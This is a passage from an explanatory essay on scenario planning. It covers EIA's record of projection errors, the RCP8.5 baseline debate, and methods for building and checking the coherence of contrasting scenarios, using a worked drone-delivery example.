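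Both cases give values for the same 28 variables, so a bank can estimate its loan losses in each and subtract one from the other. If it would lose $2 billion in the baseline and $9 billion in the severe case, the recession accounts for $7 billion. The other $2 billion is the cost of ordinary business, so a recession would not explain a bank's trouble covering it.

With a survey, the regulators don't have to defend a forecast of their own, but their baseline misses whatever the forecasters miss. Wack's five forecasters, for instance, missed the fall in American output in 1982. Such a miss is acceptable in the stress tests because the severe case covers a downturn that the baseline leaves out.

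The short horizon also helps. The OCC, which regulates national banks, ends its scenarios in the first quarter of 2029, and many economists are willing to forecast that far ahead. The drone company has no survey of forecasters for parcels in 2046, so it has to make its own judgement, and its other scenarios can then end up too close to that judgement. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) say in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* that one of the two main faults of scenario sets is that all the scenarios lie close to a path the planners see as business as usual.

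### How official baselines have fared

EIA publishes unusually full records of its projection errors. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares Reference cases going back to 1994 with what happened. For each quantity and year, EIA averages the absolute percentage errors of all the projections. If three editions projected 11, 12 and 13 for a year in which the actual value was 10, the errors are 10, 20 and 30 per cent and the average is 20 per cent. This average doesn't show whether the projections were too high or too low, so EIA also counts how many were too high.

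| Quantity | Average miss | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |

EIA projected totals much more accurately than their parts. One reason is that cars, appliances and factories last for years, so total demand changes slowly. Another is that generation from all sources has to add up to demand, so a projection with too much coal has too little of something else. These baselines are far more reliable for estimating how much electricity the country will use than for deciding whether to build a coal plant.

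The figures pool projections made one year ahead with projections made fifteen years ahead, so where misses grow with time, they understate the error a long-range planner should expect. Successive editions also share assumptions, so the 98 per cent of coal projections that were too high may reflect one or two mistakes that EIA repeated each year. And percentages exaggerate misses on small quantities. The average miss on solar was 38 billion kilowatt-hours, about a third of all American solar generation in 2021 but less than 3 per cent of what gas plants produced that year.

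Critics have faulted the IEA's solar projections for at least a decade. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) cites a 2015 conference paper on the quality of past projections and another work on whether conservative projections are holding back renewable energy. Some of this criticism treats a scenario as a prediction. When the IEA assumes slower uptake than in recent years, as it does in Current Policies, it intends the solar figure to be low, but that doesn't help anyone who used the figure to estimate how many panels the world would need.

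Climate-economy models have a similar problem with solar. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its own cost forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models. Several scenarios have less global solar capacity in 2040 than exists today, and many start from a solar cost higher than the current one. The paper attributes the problem more to outdated input data than to how the models work. For wind, the scenarios matched its forecasts well.

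### Separating the rule from the model

A baseline can be wrong because the law changed, because another input was wrong, or because the model was flawed. A better model could reduce only the third kind of error. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) describes how to isolate that error by rerunning the old model with the actual inputs and attributing any remaining error to the model.

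Suppose the drone company had adopted the current-law baseline in 2026 and checked it ten years later. By then the authority had opened 40 per cent of the routes, and the market had grown by 4 per cent a year.

| Run | Parcels open to drones in 2036 |
|---|---|
| Original baseline: 5% growth, 20% of routes | 3.26 million |
| Actual rules: 5% growth, 40% of routes | 6.52 million |
| Actual rules and growth: 4% growth, 40% of routes | 5.92 million |
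| What happened | 5.00 million |

The change in the rules added 3.26 million parcels, and slower growth took away 0.60 million. The remaining reduction of 0.92 million is model error, because the planners had assumed that every route carries about the same number of parcels and the newly opened ones carried fewer. These errors partly cancelled, so the original baseline was only 1.74 million too low. The split depends a little on the order in which the planners make the corrections. If they correct the growth rate first, the change in the rules accounts for 2.96 million.

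EIA hasn't published such a split for its own record, but its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes part of the error to the current-law rule. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar that the baseline had allowed to expire, so the projections for both were too low. Later efficiency laws made the projections of energy use too high. These misses are predictable, and EIA accepts them so that the baseline doesn't have to guess what Congress will do.

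A policy's expiry date can noticeably change a projection. After a one-year extension of the wind credit in 2020, EIA projected in its next edition that nearly half of the wind capacity added in the United States between 2021 and 2050 would be built before the credit expired. Developers in the model rushed to qualify and then largely stopped building.

EIA also ran its model with the credits extended in one earlier edition, and wind generation in 2050 was more than 40 per cent higher than in the Reference case. Solar was less exposed to the expiry rule. In the baseline with the early rush for wind, EIA let the solar credit fall to 10 per cent but not expire, because the law set no end date for the 10 per cent credit. So the expiry rule could explain a large part of the miss on wind and probably less of the miss on solar. This inference is rough because the wind estimate is for 2050, while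 the misses are for earlier years, and because the estimate comes from the model whose accuracy is in question.

Falling costs are the other likely cause. EIA says in its 2026 review that wind and solar became cheaper much faster than it had assumed. It had earlier answered critics of its renewable projections by arguing that policy remained a dominant driver of growth over the coming decade, even in runs with lower costs. That defence was reasonable while the tax credits determined which projects went ahead, but it now looks weak for solar.

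The current-law rule can't explain the misses on fossil fuels either. From about 2008, American drillers learned to extract gas from shale far more cheaply than EIA had assumed, and in some years production exceeded even EIA's high-supply case. Cheap gas displaced coal in power stations during the mid-2010s, and new environmental rules became a leading cause of coal's decline only in the 2020s. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic lowered energy demand further. Of these causes, a different cut-off date for laws could have accounted only for the environmental rules.

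A current-law baseline can be correct as a projection but still be a poor basis for a company's plans. If legislators have extended a credit every time it was due to expire, a company that plans a factory on the assumption that it will expire will probably be wrong. The company should use the current-law case to measure the effects of policy and make a separate forecast for the factory.

### The argument over RCP8.5

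In climate research, the dispute over baselines centres on RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway published in 2011. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity traps in the climate system by 2100. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level in a world of fossil-fuelled development, one of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. By 2100 that world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly three times today's amount. Hausfather calculates that warming in 2100 would be 4.9 degrees under RCP8.5 and 4.6 degrees under SSP5-8.5.

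Many people called this future "business as usual", which critics say it never was. The world would have to burn far more coal to emit that much, but coal use has levelled off and solar, wind and batteries have become cheap. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite several critiques of its plausibility, including Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) and Hausfather and Peters (2020). The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. goes further, treating SSP5-8.5 as the old set's reference case and finding that cumulative emissions are about two-thirds lower in the scenario that now represents current policy.

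Defenders reply that the high pathway was meant to show how bad things could get. Hausfather, who criticizes the label, agrees that the old high-end scenarios always represented a worst case. Researchers need such a case to study tipping points, extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. Emissions are also only one source of risk. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* notes that warming could still exceed 4 degrees with much lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate.

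The two sides disagree less about the physics than about how readers understood the pathway. It was technically a baseline, because modellers measured climate policies against scenarios that had none. But a scenario without climate policies no longer represents business as usual once governments have adopted some, and a reader who saw "business as usual" in a study of floods or harvests would naturally take the projected damage as a forecast.

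Mistaking SSP5-8.5 for the expected future also exaggerates progress. Hausfather estimates a gap of about 1.7 degrees in 2100 between SSP5-8.5 and today's current-policy path, and attributes only about 0.7 degrees of it to real progress in cutting emissions. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely, so anyone making this mistake would credit climate policy and cheap technology with more than twice what they had achieved. The critics are therefore right about the label, but their case doesn't count against studying a high-emissions world.

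The newest climate scenarios still include a high-emissions case, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say explicitly that it is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They judge the emissions of SSP5-8.5 to have become implausible. Their own High scenario reaches 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, less than half as much as SSP5-8.5, and requires governments to roll back existing climate policies. Even this scenario stretches plausibility, because the world burns considerably more fossil fuel in it than companies can extract from known deposits at today's prices and with today's technology.

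The benchmark in the new set is the Medium scenario, which keeps policy as it stood in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave out climate pledges that no policy supports yet, and they assume that existing measures continue after their announced period. They also warn against reading Medium as the most likely case. Like the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, it can therefore show what a further policy would achieve, but not whether governments will adopt one.

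### A checklist for a baseline

A planner can make most of the misreadings above less likely by writing four things next to the baseline: the rule, the cut-off date for laws, the inputs, and a sentence on whether the baseline is the expected case. The entries on laws and inputs can be long, but the drone company needs only half a page. EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) is a separate document that lists the laws and rules in the model for the agency's 2026 baseline.

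| Item | The drone company's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Market growth follows the average of the past ten years. Flight rules follow the planners' most likely case. |
| Cut-off date | Flight rules and official strategies published by 30 June 2026. Temporary permits due to end before 2030 continue until then. |
| Inputs | 10 million parcels in 2026, growing by 5% a year from 2027. 20% of routes open until the end of 2029 and 40% from 2030. |
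| Expected case? | "We think this combination more likely than any other in our table, but we give it only about one chance in four." |

The planners chose the expected case as the baseline because the board will use it to set a budget. They also keep the current-law figure of 5.3 million parcels on file to work out what any new flight rules would be worth.

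## Building supportive and non-supportive cases

The drone company's baseline puts 10.6 million parcels within reach of drones in 2046, and the planners need other cases to compare with it. A supportive case is a scenario whose outside factors favour the development under study, here drone delivery, while a non-supportive case is one whose outside factors hinder it. Planners commonly build these cases in one of four ways.

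| Method | What the drone planners would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one factor at a time | Raise market growth to 8% and leave the routes at 40% | Measures the effect of that factor | Misses effects that appear only when factors change together |
| Move several factors as a bundle | Raise growth to 8% and open 70% of routes | Shows how far the outcome could move | Hides which factor moved it |
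| Cross two factors in a grid | Combine 2% or 8% growth with 20% or 70% of routes | Includes mixed worlds | Leaves out every other factor |
| Start from stock stories | Ask what growth, collapse or transformation would mean for drones | Reaches futures that the input table excludes | Comes without numbers and may not fit the decision |

To compare the cases, the planners set the 2026 market of 10 million parcels at 100, so one point represents 100,000 parcels. In these points, the number of parcels open to drones in 2046 is 100 × (1 + growth rate)^20 × share of routes permitted. The baseline is 100 × 1.05^20 × 0.40, or 106.1.

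### Changing one factor at a time

EIA uses this method in its Annual Energy Outlook. The 2026 edition compares the baseline with ten side cases, nearly all of which change one factor or a group of closely related ones.

| Side cases | What EIA changes from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Low and high economic growth | The economy grows by 1.2% or 2.2% a year instead of 1.7% |
| Low and high oil and gas supply | Output per well, undiscovered resources and the pace of technical progress are 50% lower or higher |
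| Low and high zero-carbon technology cost | Costs fall to 40% below the baseline by 2050, or construction costs stay at their 2025 level |
| High electricity demand | Data centres install more AI servers, and each server draws more power |
| Alternative electricity | The 2024 federal limits on carbon emissions from power stations disappear |
| Alternative transportation | The latest federal emission standards for cars and trucks disappear |
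| Combination | Both sets of rules disappear |

Comparing the cases shows which factors matter for a given outcome. In most of the cases, EIA projects that the United States will produce 12.4 to 12.7 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2050, but the projection falls to 6.4 million with low supply and rises to 18.7 million with high supply. Removing the vehicle standards raises the country's petroleum use by 17 per cent but its crude production by only 2 per cent, because most of the extra fuel comes from lower exports and higher imports. Geology and drilling technology therefore matter more than vehicle rules to someone planning an oil pipeline. A single case with high oil supply and no vehicle standards would not have separated these effects.

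A case that is said to change one factor often changes several. In EIA's high-growth case, both population and output per worker grow faster than in the baseline. When EIA removes the vehicle standards, it also changes its assumptions about new electric models and charging stations. This is sensible, since carmakers would be unlikely to launch all the electric models they had planned under the old rules, but the result then reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

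The greater weakness is that the effects of single factors may not add up to their combined effect. EIA's Combination case, which removes both the vehicle standards and the power-station limits, provides a check. Petroleum use in 2050 is 17 per cent above the baseline whether EIA removes only the vehicle standards or both sets of rules. Power stations burn about 150 million tons of coal whether it removes only the power-station limits or both. The two sets of rules barely affect each other for these quantities, so a reader could safely add their effects, which is not true of the drone company's factors.

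### Moving factors together

The drone planners' supportive bundle combines 8 per cent growth with 70 per cent of routes open and gives 326.3. The non-supportive bundle combines 2 per cent growth with 20 per cent of routes open and gives 29.7. The first figure is about eleven times the second, so the board can see how much the result depends on conditions outside its control. Bundles also make sense when the factors have a common cause. For example, a government that wants a fast-growing economy may encourage online trade and relax the flight rules. Whether the conditions in a particular bundle can occur together needs a separate test.

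However, the board can't tell from the two totals whether to watch the market or the aviation authority. To find out, the planners have to run the two cases in which only one factor changes.

| Case | Growth | Routes open | Parcels in 2046 | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 40% | 106.1 | – |
| Permissive rules only | 5% | 70% | 185.7 | 79.6 |
| Strong market only | 8% | 40% | 186.4 | 80.3 |
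| Supportive bundle | 8% | 70% | 326.3 | 220.1 |

The separate gains add up to 159.9, which is 60.2 less than the gain from the bundle. The difference arises because the newly opened routes serve a larger market in the bundle. At 8 per cent growth, the whole market in 2046 is 200.8 points larger than in the baseline, and 30 per cent of those extra parcels are on the newly opened routes.

Climate modellers use the same calculation, known as factor separation. *Geographical balancing of wind power decreases storage needs in a 100% renewable European power sector* explains it with an example about ocean temperature.

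The 2022 paper compares four model runs that combine a low or high carbon dioxide concentration with small or large ice sheets. Each factor has its own effect, and the two also have a joint effect. In the drone case, the joint effect is the 60.2.

The planners can report the joint effect of 60.2 separately or divide it. If they change the rules first, the rules account for 79.6 and the market for 140.5. If they change the market first, the market accounts for 80.3 and the rules for 139.8. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) describes a method that avoids choosing an order by splitting each joint effect equally among the factors that produce it. The rules then account for 109.7 and the market for 110.4. A full separation needs a run for every combination of changed and unchanged factors, so two factors need four runs, five need 32 and ten need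 1,024.

In the non-supportive case, the two losses partly overlap. Strict rules alone remove 53.1 and a weak market alone removes 46.7. Together they leave 29.7, not the 6.4 that adding the losses would give, because the closed routes would have carried fewer parcels in a weak market anyway.

The near-tie between the rules and the market also depends on the levels the planners chose. If "permissive" meant 60 per cent of routes instead of 70, the rules alone would add 53.1, and the market would look clearly more important. The split therefore ranks the effects of these particular changes, not the importance of the two factors in general.

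### Crossing two factors in a grid

A two-by-two grid combines two levels of each of two factors into four scenarios. Wack's first grid, reproduced in a Berrett-Koehler book on scenario methods, crossed a large or small supply of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil regime. The drone company's grid similarly crosses a market with a set of rules.

| | Strict rules (20% of routes) | Permissive rules (70% of routes) |
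|---|---|---|
| Weak market (2% growth) | 29.7 | 104.0 |
| Strong market (8% growth) | 93.2 | 326.3 |

The two bundles are corners of the grid, which also includes two mixed worlds that a set made only of bundles would leave out. Both mixed worlds have totals close to the baseline of 106.1, so a board that looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the existing plan would do for either. The worlds differ in how many parcels each route carries. With a weak market and permissive rules, each 1 per cent of the routes carries about 149,000 parcels a year, and the company needs to cover a wide area cheaply. With a strong market and strict rules, that figure rises to about 466,000, and the company needs a lot of capacity on the few routes it may fly.

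*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a standard procedure from a textbook by George Wright and George Cairns for building a scenario grid. A group lists the forces that could shape the future, sorts them into clusters and gives each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. It then ranks the clusters by impact and uncertainty and crosses the top two to form the grid. Smaller groups write a story for each corner, covering the main events, their order, and who causes them and why.

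If the group finds one of the corners implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the group should merge them and use the next factor on the list as the second axis. For example, if the drone planners decided that no authority would open the suburbs while the parcel market stagnated, they would merge the market and the rules into one factor and might use the arrival of a rival operator as the other.

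### Is the grid too simple?

Critics of the grid mainly complain that it reduces the future to two factors and pushes people towards extremes. Bishop and colleagues, who otherwise like the method, consider it almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

A third factor can easily upset the drone company's results, and the board would not see this from the grid. Suppose a rival enters the region and takes half of the parcels open to drones. In the supportive corner, the company could then carry at most 163.1, less than the 185.7 it could carry with permissive rules, ordinary market growth and no rival.

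Roth and colleagues also object to how planners define the axes. Their example is a published grid about digital technology, in which one axis runs from proactive public policy to laissez-faire and the other from one style of management to another. A company could use both styles or neither, but the grid has no place for those futures. Roth and colleagues would turn each end of each axis into a separate yes-or-no question. The four questions give 16 combinations, and the original grid showed four of them.

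This objection is weaker when the axis is a number. Drones can't have access to 20 per cent and 70 per cent of the routes at the same time, so no "both" case is missing. The objection still applies to many grids, because workshop groups usually label their axes in words. The proposed solution also requires someone to choose among 16 futures.

The complaint about extremes also applies to the drone grid. Three of its corners are below 105 and the fourth is above 326. The grid omits two ordinary futures, in which only the market or only the rules turn out better than expected, and each of these gives about 186. A board that saw only the corners might think it had to prepare for either a modest business or an enormous one.

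Defenders reply that the grid is quick and produces distinct stories. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the grid's advantages and says planners often use it to test whether a policy would work under different external conditions. British government guidance quoted by FoAM recommends it for much the same purpose, usually for 10 to 20 years ahead.

The claim that the grid is easy is more doubtful. Bishop and colleagues scored scenario techniques for difficulty from 1 to 4, and the grid got 2.6. Morphological analysis, which allows any number of factors and levels, got 2.3. These scores only average three authors' opinions, but they don't suggest that planners choose the grid because the alternatives are harder. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) finds that even planners of the same school interpret this seemingly simple method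 in significantly different ways.

Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz compared the grid with other methods in a chapter of Inayatullah and Milojević's *CLA 2.0* (2015). In two workshops, they applied four methods to the same research on the future of civil society in Britain and Ireland. The grid crossed top-down with bottom-up institutions, and personal with shared identity. It produced four coherent worlds that participants could easily compare and anyone could trace back to the research. But the conversation produced few new ideas, and all four worlds were about the nation as a whole. Causal layered analysis, a method for examining the beliefs and metaphors behind a problem, led to one international, one national and one local scenario.

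The comparison was small and informal. The participants were mostly colleagues at a futures consultancy, the sessions were short, and Schultz had developed one of the competing methods. Nobody measured whether any of the scenarios led to better decisions. Still, Curry and Schultz rightly warn that sorting the future into four boxes can make people feel they have covered it when they have considered only two of its uncertainties.

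The grid yields distinct stories, as its defenders argue, but its critics are right that it covers too little. Planners with a model can easily fix part of this problem. The drone company's planners can calculate all nine combinations of growth and routes in a few minutes, then test a rival in each corner, before deciding which futures deserve a story. Planners without a model can add an emerging issue to each corner and work out its consequences, which Curry and Schultz report as a colleague's suggestion.

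### Starting from stock stories

In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, the futures researcher Jim Dator (2009) takes a different approach. He collected images of the future from corporate plans, laws, political speeches, science fiction and opinion polls, and concluded that nearly all of them fit one of four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Discipline means that people organise life around values they consider more important than growth, and transformation means that technology changes the basic conditions of life. The table applies the four types to the drone company.

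| Story type | A version for the drone company in 2046 |
|---|---|
| Continued growth | People order more every year, and the authority gradually opens more routes |
| Collapse | A long slump halves the parcel market, and drones bring medicine to towns that have lost their shops |
| Discipline | Residents choose quiet skies and buy less, and the city pays for a small fleet that carries only urgent goods |
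| Transformation | Neighbourhood workshops make most goods on demand, and drones carry materials instead of finished products |

These stories can describe futures outside the range of the planners' numbers. The lowest growth rate in the input table is 2 per cent, so even the non-supportive case has a larger parcel market in 2046 than in 2026. In the collapse story, the market falls from 100 to 50. With 40 per cent of routes open, drones could then carry only 20.0, about a third less than in the non-supportive case.

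Dator distinguishes his types from high, medium and low versions of the same variables. He also rejects the idea of best and worst cases, because some people would welcome the simpler life that follows a collapse and every disaster has winners. His claim that all four types are equally likely in the long run is harder to accept, because he gives no evidence for it. It is more useful as a rule to give each type equal attention.

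It is hard to get people to pay attention to scenarios, particularly collapse. For most of Dator's career, clients didn't want to consider that their own organisation might fail, and he says that even futurists who use similar types often leave collapse out. When Curry and Schultz tried stock stories in their workshops, participants dropped collapse because time was short. Dator prefers to immerse people in an unfamiliar future before they can argue with it. In 2006 his colleagues in Hawaii furnished four rooms as different versions of the islands in 2050 and led more than 500 residents into them without preparation.

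Ready-made stories save a group from having to find its own, but Bishop and colleagues warn that clients may find them irrelevant and feel less committed to them. In the Curry and Schultz trial, they were perhaps the least successful method, partly because participants had to learn the types before using them. The stories also gave few details of how each future would come about. For the drone company, they are probably most useful for checking the input table for assumptions the planners made without noticing.

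Policy Horizons Canada's *Scenarios in the Horizons Foresight Method* (2018) mentions simpler ready-made sets. One set contains a future that gets worse, a future that stays the same and a future that people aspire to. Another, called "three bears", contains a small, a medium and a large change. These sets are quicker to explain than Dator's types, but they rank futures from bad to good, or from small to large change, which he was trying to avoid.

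### Common faults in contrasting cases

Planners can spoil any of these methods by choosing cases that hardly differ. If the drone company's planners tried growth of 4.5 and 5.5 per cent with 38 and 42 per cent of routes open, they would get 91.6 and 122.5, and much the same plan would suit both. EIA's range for economic growth also looks narrow, because the 2.2 per cent in its high case only matches the average American growth rate from 2000 to 2025. EIA says it is developing the ability to model much higher and lower rates. During the shale boom, its high-supply case for natural gas also proved too low in some years.

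Readers given a best, a worst and a middle case tend to take the middle one as the forecast. Bishop and colleagues report that clients almost always chose it, and so lost the benefit of considering the others. They wrote in 2007 that planners had given up this format, but the forecasting textbook OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* still describes it as usual. Naming cases after their contents helps, because a name like "Busy market, closed suburbs" gives readers less reason to look for the safe option than "medium" does.

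The supportive case should include drawbacks, or it will only advertise the project. In the drone company's supportive case, 32.6 million parcels are open to drones. If each parcel needed its own flight, and drones still had one serious accident in every 10 million flights, the region would have about three serious accidents a year. Permissive rules would also attract rivals, and a booming market would raise the price of land for depots. The non-supportive case might have cheap land and no rivals.

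Uneven steps can mislead as well. The planners moved growth by 3 percentage points in each direction, but they moved the share of routes up by 30 points and down by only 20. This partly explains why the supportive gain of 220.1 is almost three times the non-supportive loss of 76.4. If they had raised the share by only 20 points, to 60 per cent, the gain would have been 173.5, still more than twice the loss, because growth compounds and the two factors multiply each other. Measured as a ratio, the non-supportive change is larger, since the supportive case is 3.1 times the baseline and the baseline is 3.6 times the non-supportive case.

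Uneven steps are justified when the real possibilities are uneven. The 70 per cent level exists because opening the suburbs would add a large block of routes at once, and moving it to 60 for symmetry would describe a rule that nobody has proposed. EIA's set is also uneven, with a case for high electricity demand but none for low. The planners should still give the reason for each step. Carlsen and colleagues count an arbitrary mixture of mild and extreme scenarios among the main faults of scenario sets.

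Finally, "supportive" means little until the planner says what the case supports and for whom. In EIA's high-supply case, cheap gas is good for gas-fired power stations but bad for wind farms, and developers add less than a fifth of the wind capacity that they add in the low-supply case. In the drone company's supportive case, drones may carry more parcels, but the company's profits may not benefit if rivals take most of the business. The case is also hardly supportive for a van driver or someone who lives under a flight path.

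## Checking that each scenario is coherent

So far the drone company's supportive case has only two outside factors, and it is easy to see that 8 per cent growth and 70 per cent of routes open can go together. A written scenario has many more, including the economy, rivals, the public mood and investors' willingness to pay for aircraft. Assumptions about these factors can each be plausible even when the combination is not. For example, a region's economy might slump for twenty years, or its parcel market might more than quadruple in that time, but it would be very strange for both to happen at once.

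That contradiction is easy to notice because it involves only two assumptions. Suppose drones fly over the suburbs, residents distrust them and investors keep buying aircraft. These assumptions could all hold, since many industries do well despite being disliked. But residents' complaints may also lead the aviation authority to close the suburbs to drones, when investors were counting on flying there. Whether the scenario is coherent depends on how strong each effect is, and people are poor at adding up such effects in their heads.

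*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) uses a ten-factor example to show how hard it is to build a coherent scenario by discussion. Each factor might influence the other nine, which gives 90 possible links. About half of them usually matter, so the group has to weigh some 45 links at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can reliably handle about seven interacting items, and later research put the number even lower. If each factor has three levels, there are also 59,049 possible combinations, so a workshop that settles on four good ones can't know which other good ones it missed.

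Kahn thought that formal techniques got in the way of thinking about the problem, and most scenario workshops still do without them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) point out in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* that even groups using a two-by-two grid choose only two factors systematically and fill in the rest by intuition. This reliance on intuition is most awkward when the stories supply the inputs for a computer model. In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) repeat an older complaint that researchers use much simpler procedures for such stories than for the models, although society is just as hard to analyse as nature.

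### Striking out impossible pairs

The simplest systematic check is morphological analysis, which the British government used for its recent AI scenarios. Planners list the factors and their levels in a table, compare each level with every level of the other factors, and mark the pairs that can't coexist. They then discard any combination that contains a marked pair.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
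| Regional economy in 2046 | Smaller than in 2026, slightly larger, or much larger |
| Growth of the parcel market | 2, 5 or 8% a year |
| Routes open to drones | 20, 40 or 70% |
| Rival drone operator | None or one |

This table has 54 combinations. The drone planners rule out the six that pair a smaller economy with 8 per cent growth. They also rule out the nine that pair a rival with 20 per cent of routes open, because they think nobody would build a second network to fly over farmland and water. One combination is in both groups, so 40 remain.

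Anyone on the board can follow this and challenge a strike. The second strike is worth challenging, since a rival might arrive early, hoping that the rules will loosen. The planners should therefore record the reason for each strike and whether it rests on logic or on their own judgement.

A yes-or-no test has no way to record that a pair of assumptions is odd but possible. For example, the economy could grow much larger while parcels grow by only 2 per cent, because richer people might go back to shopping in person. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three assumptions are combined. If each of three carriers might win 40 per cent of the parcel market, any two could reach that share together, but all three would need 120 per cent of the market.

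### Scoring the pairs

Planners can score pairs to distinguish odd ones from impossible ones. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a scale from −3, for levels that strongly conflict, to +3, for levels that fit together very well. A whole combination's score is the average over all its pairs.

The example is a hypothetical Finnish company that sells electricity and is affected by six outside factors. Three of them are enough to show the method: the kind of competitors it faces (four levels), the share of customers who leave each year (three levels) and the pace of digitalisation (three levels). These give 36 combinations, each with three pairs of levels to score.

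| Combination | Competitors and customer losses | Competitors and digitalisation | Customer losses and digitalisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1 1 1]: traditional competitors, under 8% of customers leave, slow digitalisation | +3 | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| [4 1 1]: newcomers from other industries, under 8% leave, slow digitalisation | −3 | −3 | +3 | −1 |

The two combinations differ only in the competitors. Newcomers from other industries would probably win customers and bring new technology, so they don't fit a market in which few people switch and little changes. The same newcomers score +3 when paired with a market in which more than 15 per cent of customers leave each year.

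The six most consistent of the 36 futures are [1 1 1], which scores 3, [4 3 3], which scores 2.67, and [1 2 1], [2 1 1], [3 3 3] and [4 3 2], which score 2.33 each. The top two have no level in common, so highly consistent futures aren't necessarily similar. Seeve and Vilkkumaa deliberately leave probabilities out of the ranking at this stage because people who estimate them tend to drift towards business as usual.

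Scores from different tables aren't comparable. When the company uses all six factors, there are 1,728 combinations, and the hundred best score between 1.2 and 1.73. These futures aren't necessarily worse than the ones above, because each has 15 pairs, and it is much harder for 15 pairs to fit well than for three.

A more serious flaw is that the average can be high even when one pair is impossible. Ten factors form 45 pairs. If 44 of them score +2 and the last is a contradiction that scores −3, the average is 1.89. A scenario with no contradiction, in which every pair scores +1, averages 1 and ranks lower. Changing one pair from +2 to −3 lowers the first scenario's average by only 0.11, and the drop gets smaller as planners add factors.

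Seeve and Vilkkumaa therefore mention a scale on which the worst score is minus infinity. A single pair with that score makes a scenario's average minus infinity, which rules out every scenario containing the pair. With ten factors of four levels each, one hasty judgement can then eliminate 65,536 of the 1,048,576 combinations. It seems best to reserve minus infinity for contradictions of logic or arithmetic, and to show each scenario's worst pair beside its average.

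Seeve and Vilkkumaa also describe a real table of that size. In 2017 Finland's National Emergency Supply Organisation, which keeps vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis, built scenarios for 2030 from ten factors with four levels each. Consultants supplied the 720 scores such a table needs, and the organisation's own people checked them and changed some. A computer then kept the 10,000 most consistent combinations, and the project group picked five of them.

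Seeve and Vilkkumaa's program ranks the combinations of 14 four-level factors in under ten seconds on a laptop, but people would first have to agree on 1,456 scores.

### Cross-impact balance

A consistency score shows how well two levels fit together but not whether one helps cause the other. Cross-impact balance takes this influence into account. Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. Experts judge how strongly each level of a factor promotes or hinders each level of every other factor, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Each judgement runs in one direction, so experts score the effect of rules on trust separately from the effect of trust on rules.

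A scenario passes if, for every factor, its level is the one that the rest of the scenario favours most. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, states this as an inequality. Let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the push that level k of factor i gives to level l of factor j, and let zⱼ be the level of factor j in the scenario. Then for every factor j and every level l:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

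The left side is the sum of the pushes on the level in the scenario, and the right side is the sum of the pushes on any alternative level. A tie counts as a pass.

The drone planners try this with three factors of two levels each: flight rules, public trust in drones, and investment in drone delivery.

| Push from | On permissive rules | On high trust | On strong investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive rules | – | −1 | +2 |
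| High trust | +2 | – | +1 |
| Strong investment | +1 | +2 | – |

Permissive rules attract investors but put more drones overhead, which annoys some residents. High trust reassures investors and makes it easier for the authority to relax the rules. Strong investment pays for quieter and safer aircraft, which raise trust, and for the test flights the authority wants. Switching a factor to its opposite level reverses the sign of its effects, so strict rules push strong investment by −2 and high trust by +1. The sign also reverses when the affected factor is switched, so anything that pushes strong investment by +2 pushes weak investment by −2.

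In the world with permissive rules, high trust and strong investment, the rules receive +2 from trust and +1 from investment, for a total of +3. Trust receives −1 from the rules and +2 from investment, for a total of +1. Investment receives +2 and +1, for a total of +3. All three totals are positive, so the world passes the coherence check.

The next table gives the totals for all eight worlds. Each total is the push toward the level that the world contains. The alternative level has the same total with the opposite sign, so a world with any negative total fails. Opposite worlds have identical totals and share a row.

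| World | Opposite world | Rules | Trust | Investment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, high trust, strong investment | Strict, low trust, weak investment | +3 | +1 | +3 | Both pass |
| Permissive, high trust, weak investment | Strict, low trust, strong investment | +1 | −3 | −3 | Both fail |
| Permissive, low trust, strong investment | Strict, high trust, weak investment | −1 | −1 | +1 | Both fail |
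| Permissive, low trust, weak investment | Strict, high trust, strong investment | −3 | +3 | −1 | Both fail |

Only two of the eight worlds pass. The believable story in the third row, about a disliked but booming industry, fails on two factors. Distrust pushes the authority towards strict rules more strongly than investment pushes it towards lenient ones, and the investors' quieter aircraft should have raised trust.

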